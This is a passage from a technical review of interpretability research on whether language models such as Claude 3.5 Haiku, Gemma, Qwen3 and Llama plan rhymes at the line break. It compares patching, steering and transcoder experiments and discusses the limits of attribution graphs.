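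The patch also changed the start of the new line, which opened with the last word of the donor's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. Some change like this is inevitable, because replacing the final layer at the last prompt token makes the model predict the first word exactly as it would after the donor poem. Gemma therefore began its line as if it were continuing the donor poem, but still didn't end on the donor's rhyme.

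Three controls checked the procedure:

- Replacing a newline's vector with itself changed no probability by more than about 1 in 70 million, in all 42 runs.
- A donor whose third line ended in a different word with the *same* rhyme left the recipient's rhyming rate roughly unchanged, at 114 of 420 lines compared with 136 without the patch ($p = 0.11$).
- Patching a token in the middle of a line, before the two poems differ, had no effect at all, as it should. An earlier version of the code failed this check, which led Jacopin to a real error.

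The controls show that the code replaces what it is supposed to replace and that patching doesn't disturb rhymes in general, but they don't include a patch that changes the rhyme. The natural one to add would be a patch at the last word of the third line, which should change the rhyme if Gemma reads the sound from there.

Ma and Rui ran that comparison on other small models. Replacing the last word's activations at every layer produced the donor's rhyme in 37% of lines in Gemma 3 1B and 78% in Gemma 3 4B, while replacing the newline's activations did so in 1% and 0%. The result for Gemma 2 2B, which is between these two in size, fits the same pattern, although the models belong to different generations and Ma and Rui supplied the first words of the line.

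### How strong the negative result is

Jacopin puts the smallest rate that the patching experiment could have distinguished from the baseline at 1.4%, or about 18 lines. This standard is fairly strict because it requires that the two confidence intervals not overlap. An ordinary significance test would have given a p-value of about 0.05 with 13 redirected lines instead of 11. The experiment therefore can't rule out a very small effect. The tests also treat the lines as independent, although they come from only seven pairings.

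A large effect is much easier to exclude. Gemma rhymes in only about 28% of its unpatched lines, so even complete control from the newline would produce the donor's rhyme in roughly 350 lines, not 1,260. The detectable rate, as a share of that maximum, is

$$\frac{1.4\%}{28\%} = 5\%$$

If the newline had determined even one in ten rhymes, the effect would have been about twice the smallest we could detect. If it determined Gemma's rhyme in half of the poems, about the share in which Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in Claude, we would expect the patch to redirect about 14% of lines. It redirected less than 1%, so planning in only some poems would not explain the result either.

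This is good evidence that the newline does not determine the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B when the original cue is still in the text. As in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the newline could still serve as a backup when the model can't read the last word.

Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed often enough for the patching test. The test requires poems whose third line begins a new couplet, so that changing that line's last word changes the rhyme the fourth line needs. On such poems, Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines, below the 15% Jacopin required to detect a redirected rhyme. Gemma rhymed in 20% to 42%, depending on the poem. A model that usually fails to rhyme may not prepare for a rhyme, which is another reason not to generalise from it.

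The result is not direct evidence about larger models. The same kind of intervention redirected 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues found that steering the newline had a pronounced effect in Gemma 2 9B but not in any smaller model. Within the Gemma 2 family, the newline may therefore begin to matter between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Jacopin's pairs of poems could be used to test the 9B model directly.

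The result also does not show that Gemma 2 2B improvises. Jacopin drew that conclusion in an earlier version but withdrew it after reviewers objected. He now says only that the experiments did not recover a plan at the newline. Halfway through the fourth line, the model could still read the sound of "about" from the third line and choose its last few words to match. Replacing the newline would not prevent this.

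## Where the direct tests agree with the replacement-model account and where they depart from it

Lindsey and colleagues make three claims about one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku: it settles on a particular word or a few candidates, it holds them at the newline, and they shape the middle of the next line. The researchers wrote only that they suspect similar mechanisms exist beyond their examples and cannot guarantee it, but readers of the study often conclude that capable models generally rhyme this way.

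The table compares the main interventions on these points.

| Model | Method | Site that works | Word or sound | Effect on the middle words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues: suppressing and injecting transcoder features | Newline | Word | Printed lines lead up to the new ending |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: steering with an edited description | Newline, the only site tried | Word, but the subject changed too | Some lines adapt |
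| Gemma 3 27B | Ma and Rui: patching | Last word in early layers, newline from about layer 30 | Sound | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Maar and colleagues: steering | Last word and newline | Sound, with weak control of the word | They favour the new rhyme |
| Other Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama models | Maar and colleagues: steering | Last word | Sound | They favour the new rhyme, less so in small models |
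| Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Ma and Rui: patching | Last word | Sound | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Hanna and Ameisen: replacing sound features | End of the first line, the only site tried | Sound | They change, but barely favour the new rhyme |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jacopin: patching | None found; only the newline was a real test | Neither | The rhyme stays, though the opening sometimes changes |
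| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Jacopin: injecting transcoder features | Last token before the rhyme | Word | None possible, as the prompt supplied them |

The direct tests and the replacement-model account agree most clearly about the rhyme sound. In Claude's graph, features for the sound of "it" activate the features for "rabbit" and "habit", so the model represents a sound before it represents a word. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also represent a rhyme sound at the newline and use it. They seem to have the first half of Claude's circuit, but there is little evidence that they have the second half, in which the newline already represents a particular word.

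One of Ma and Rui's results fits this reading. In Gemma 3 27B, attention heads carry the rhyme sound to the newline, and replacing the MLP outputs there did not change the rhyme, whereas Claude's "rabbit" features act through MLP outputs. If Gemma's MLPs turned the sound into a chosen word at the newline, replacing their outputs might have changed the ending. The test isn't decisive, because the attention heads were left intact and still delivered the original sound.

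Gemma 3 27B also depends less exclusively on the newline than the Claude study suggests, since it can rhyme using either the newline or the last word. Claude may be able to do the same, because the position sweep tried only features for whole words and never replaced the sound at "it".

The evidence from Claude about the middle of the line consists of printed examples and one attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues reported no measure of how much the words in the rewritten lines favoured the new endings. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen measured this in open models and reached different conclusions.

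### Two tests of the words before the rhyme

Maar and colleagues' results match those of Hanna and Ameisen on the trend with model size but differ on whether the earlier words in a steered line lead up to its new rhyme. Maar and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's. Both studies tested Qwen3 models, and both removed a line's last word and had the model supply a new one.

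The comparison is also nearly the same. Let $y_B$ be the words written for rhyme $B$, and $y_A$ the words written for another rhyme. Both tests ask how much more often $y_B$ leads to an ending in $B$:

$$G(c) = \Pr(B \mid y_B, c) - \Pr(B \mid y_A, c)$$

Here $c$ is everything else that could influence the choice. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so $c$ contained no information about the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, so the model was still being steered towards $B$ when it chose the last word. A line can make a rhyme more likely when the model has no other information about it, but have almost no effect when the model already has a strong signal.

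An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the words in $y_B$ multiply the odds of an ending in $B$ by ten. If the chance of that ending is 2% without any signal, it rises to 17%, an increase that Maar and colleagues' test would easily detect. Suppose instead that steering succeeds almost completely in 40% of couplets, giving odds of 100 to 1, and fails almost completely in the rest, giving odds of 1 to 1,000. The same factor of ten raises the overall rate only from 39.7% to 40.6%.

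This explanation requires that steering either almost always works or almost never works on a given couplet. If every couplet instead had a 40% chance of switching, the same words would raise the rate to 87%, and Hanna and Ameisen would almost certainly have noticed. They report averages, which don't distinguish these cases. How they chose the last word may also matter. If they took only the most likely one, as they did when generating the couplets, they would not see a word's probability rise from 5% to 30% when another word was still more likely.

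The studies also used different steering methods. Maar and colleagues added the difference between average activations, which can carry meaning as well as sound. Hanna and Ameisen changed features that respond mostly to short word fragments, so their intervention probably carried less meaning. Maar and colleagues' steered lines may therefore favour the new rhyme partly because of their subject matter.

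Meaning could help explain Maar and colleagues' results for unsteered lines as well. After a first line about a bird's wing, the second line will often be about flight and song, which makes "sing" a likely ending even when the first line is removed. Their chance estimate doesn't correct for this effect, because it uses lines written for other rhyme families, which often have other subjects. Hanna and Ameisen kept the subject more nearly constant by using the same first line in both conditions.

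Maar and colleagues can detect a small preference for the rhyme but can't be sure what caused it, while Hanna and Ameisen control the subject better but could miss a preference that the steering makes unnecessary. Scoring the same Qwen3 lines with and without the first line and steering would show how much of the conflict between their results comes from the test.

Both results can hold if Qwen3's words tend towards the rhyme but the model doesn't rely on this tendency to reach it. This is weaker than the account of Claude, in which the planned word "rabbit" leads the model to write "like a". It is also unclear whether an earlier influence on the line improves the verse. Among outputs that rhymed reliably, Maar and colleagues found that an earlier influence did not necessarily go with better rhyming, and some lines reached a suitable rhyme word too soon.

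### Size, training and tokenisation

Model size explains part of the difference at the newline. Within Gemma 3, patching the newline changed the rhyme at 27B but not at 1B, 4B or 12B. Within Gemma 2, steering at the newline changed the rhyme at 9B, but neither steering nor patching did at 2B. Size alone isn't enough, though, because Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger than Gemma 3 27B and don't use the newline.

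Claude Haiku is hard to place on this scale because Anthropic has not published its size. Jacopin's description of it as two to three orders of magnitude larger than the open models in his study can only be an estimate. Comparisons that use transcoders are also a poor guide to the effect of size. For both rhymes Jacopin tested in Qwen3, injection had a larger relative effect in the 0.6B model than in the 1.7B model, and he suggests that transcoder quality could account for this.

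Differences between model families point to architecture or training, but nobody has isolated a cause. Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the cause, since newline steering works in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, acquiring a mechanism when it reduces the training loss enough. On this view, two equally capable models could rhyme in different ways because only one happened to learn to store the rhyme sound at the line break.

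Maar and colleagues' work on other tasks supports the idea of separate mechanisms. The two heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head matters most. However, Hanna and Ameisen note that some circuits look similar across very different models. For example, the multi-step reasoning circuit in Gemma 2 2B resembles the one in Claude. The contrast between Claude and small models is therefore not something we should expect from every comparison of a large model with a small one.

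Tokenisation is another possible cause. Every open model known to use the newline belongs to the Gemma family, which encodes the comma and the newline separately, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them. A separate newline token might be an easier place to store a rhyme.

Two observations count against the tokenizer explanation. The smaller Gemma 3 models have the same tokenizer as the 27B model but don't use the newline. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print, such as the one ending in "reddish brick", don't end in a comma, so Qwen3 and Llama should encode the newline as a separate token. Yet steering at the newline had little effect in those models.

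Gemma's vocabulary has about 260,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 in Llama 3 and 152,000 in Qwen3. This difference is an unlikely cause too, because Maar and colleagues saw little change when they kept only first lines ending in single-token words. They also compared the token embeddings of rhyming words and found no difference that would explain which models rhyme well.

### How the researchers found their features

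Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a word Claude had written, while Jacopin's selection method favoured features that produce a word immediately. This difference could explain why his feature injections did not change the rhyme.

The replacement-model account cannot explain the results of activation patching, which doesn't rely on features. Replacing Gemma 2 2B's whole vector at the newline left the rhyme almost unchanged, and Ma and Rui found the same in most larger open models. Tracing backwards doesn't always lead to a planned word at the newline either. Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs on Qwen3 and mostly found features representing sounds, which first appeared about halfway through the second line.

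The choice of method therefore affects how we interpret Jacopin's transcoder experiments, but it doesn't remove the difference between Claude and these models. The remaining possibility is that the Claude researchers drew the wrong conclusion because the replacement model works differently from Claude itself.

### What an attribution graph can leave out

Attention is the most important gap for this question. An attention head at position $i$ combines information from earlier positions:

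$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much the head takes from position $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. (The formula leaves out normalisation.) A small change in the activations can affect both:

$$\delta\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,\delta\mathbf{h}_j \;+\; \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

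An attribution graph includes the first sum, which describes a change in the information the head copies. It leaves out the second, which describes a change in which positions the head attends to, because the method freezes the attention weights.

Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment on Claude. When the model gives the opposite of "small" in French, features for the idea of an antonym help produce "large", apparently by changing what attention heads attend to. The graph cannot show that step, and the researchers call the case "a kind of 'counterexample'" to their approach. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a small model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" seems to have little influence in the graph, and they suspect it works mainly by directing attention.

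In Qwen3's rhyme circuit, features that mark an approaching line end make the model attend back to the first line. The graph could show "-ayed" information arriving in the second line, but not that these features caused the model to retrieve it, so Hanna and Ameisen had to establish that by intervening. If Claude also attends back to "it" near the end of the line, its graph would omit the features that trigger this step.

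The error terms, which correct the transcoder's mistakes in reproducing each MLP's output, create another gap because error nodes in the graph connect to later features but not to earlier ones. If part of the rhyme information at the newline is in the error, a researcher can see its effect on "rabbit" but can't trace it back to the word "it".

The transcoder can also miss information that it has no feature for. This may be one reason Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems. A sound or plan spread across many weakly active features would be easy to overlook, even if it had a large effect on the network's output.

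Researchers also prune the graph before reading it. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Pruning could hide a second, direct route from "it" to the end of the line. That route might contribute too little to stay in the graph while the newline supplies the rhyme, but could take over if the newline failed. Gemma 3 27B has two routes, so the absence of a second one from Claude's pruned graph is weak evidence that Claude has only one.

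#### When the features fit but the mechanism differs

A transcoder could reproduce the MLP outputs well and still compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions may not match the graph's predictions, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect it predicts or because a chain of several steps in the graph does not exist in Claude.

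*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one version of the problem in a small Boolean network whose true workings the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the network's outputs but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, which left out the intermediate steps. The researchers were still adding case studies when they published the result, so it is unclear how often this happens in language models.

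This error would be more likely to hide a chain from "it" through a rhyme sound to "rabbit" than to create a false one. It could also put a step in the wrong layer, since a cross-layer feature reads at one layer and writes to many. It is less likely to put the plan at the wrong token, because a transcoder feature works at a single position and only the original model's attention moves information between positions. The claim that the newline matters is therefore probably more reliable than the exact sequence of features in the graph.

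### What the other models contradict

The failures in open models contradict the claim that models choose a word at the newline whenever they write rhyming verse. They also show that a model can encode the rhyme at the newline and rhyme well without using the information encoded there. They don't show that the graph for Claude was wrong, because no outside researcher has repeated the experiment on Claude.

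The key evidence for Claude also comes partly from the original network. Lindsey and colleagues changed that network's activations and let it write new lines. The endings changed, and in the printed examples many of the words leading up to them changed too. If the graph is wrong, they may have misunderstood why the intervention worked, but the original network still produced those lines. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such interventions generally agree with their graphs in broad terms, with some deviations.

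The experiment is still partly circular, because the intervention used directions taken from the same transcoder features that make up the graph. The "rabbit" direction might combine a word, a sound and a subject that Claude handles separately. Suppressing it would then change the line even if Claude had no single representation of "rabbit" as its planned ending. So although the experiment shows that this direction affects what Claude writes, it can't establish that the transcoder has divided Claude's activity into the right parts.

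The later experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduces this dependence. In a test separate from their steering of Claude Opus 4.6, they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's newline activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, and Haiku ended its line with "mouse". The test used no transcoder features, although the earlier transcoder work had guided the choice of layer. The edit also changed the carrots to cheese, so it altered the subject as well as the planned word.

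A test would avoid both problems if it swapped the newline's activations between two Claude prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. Both sets of activations would come from Claude, and using last words such as "fright" and "fear" would keep the subject nearly the same. The test could follow the design of Ma and Rui's experiment on Gemma 3 27B, but only Anthropic can run it on Claude.
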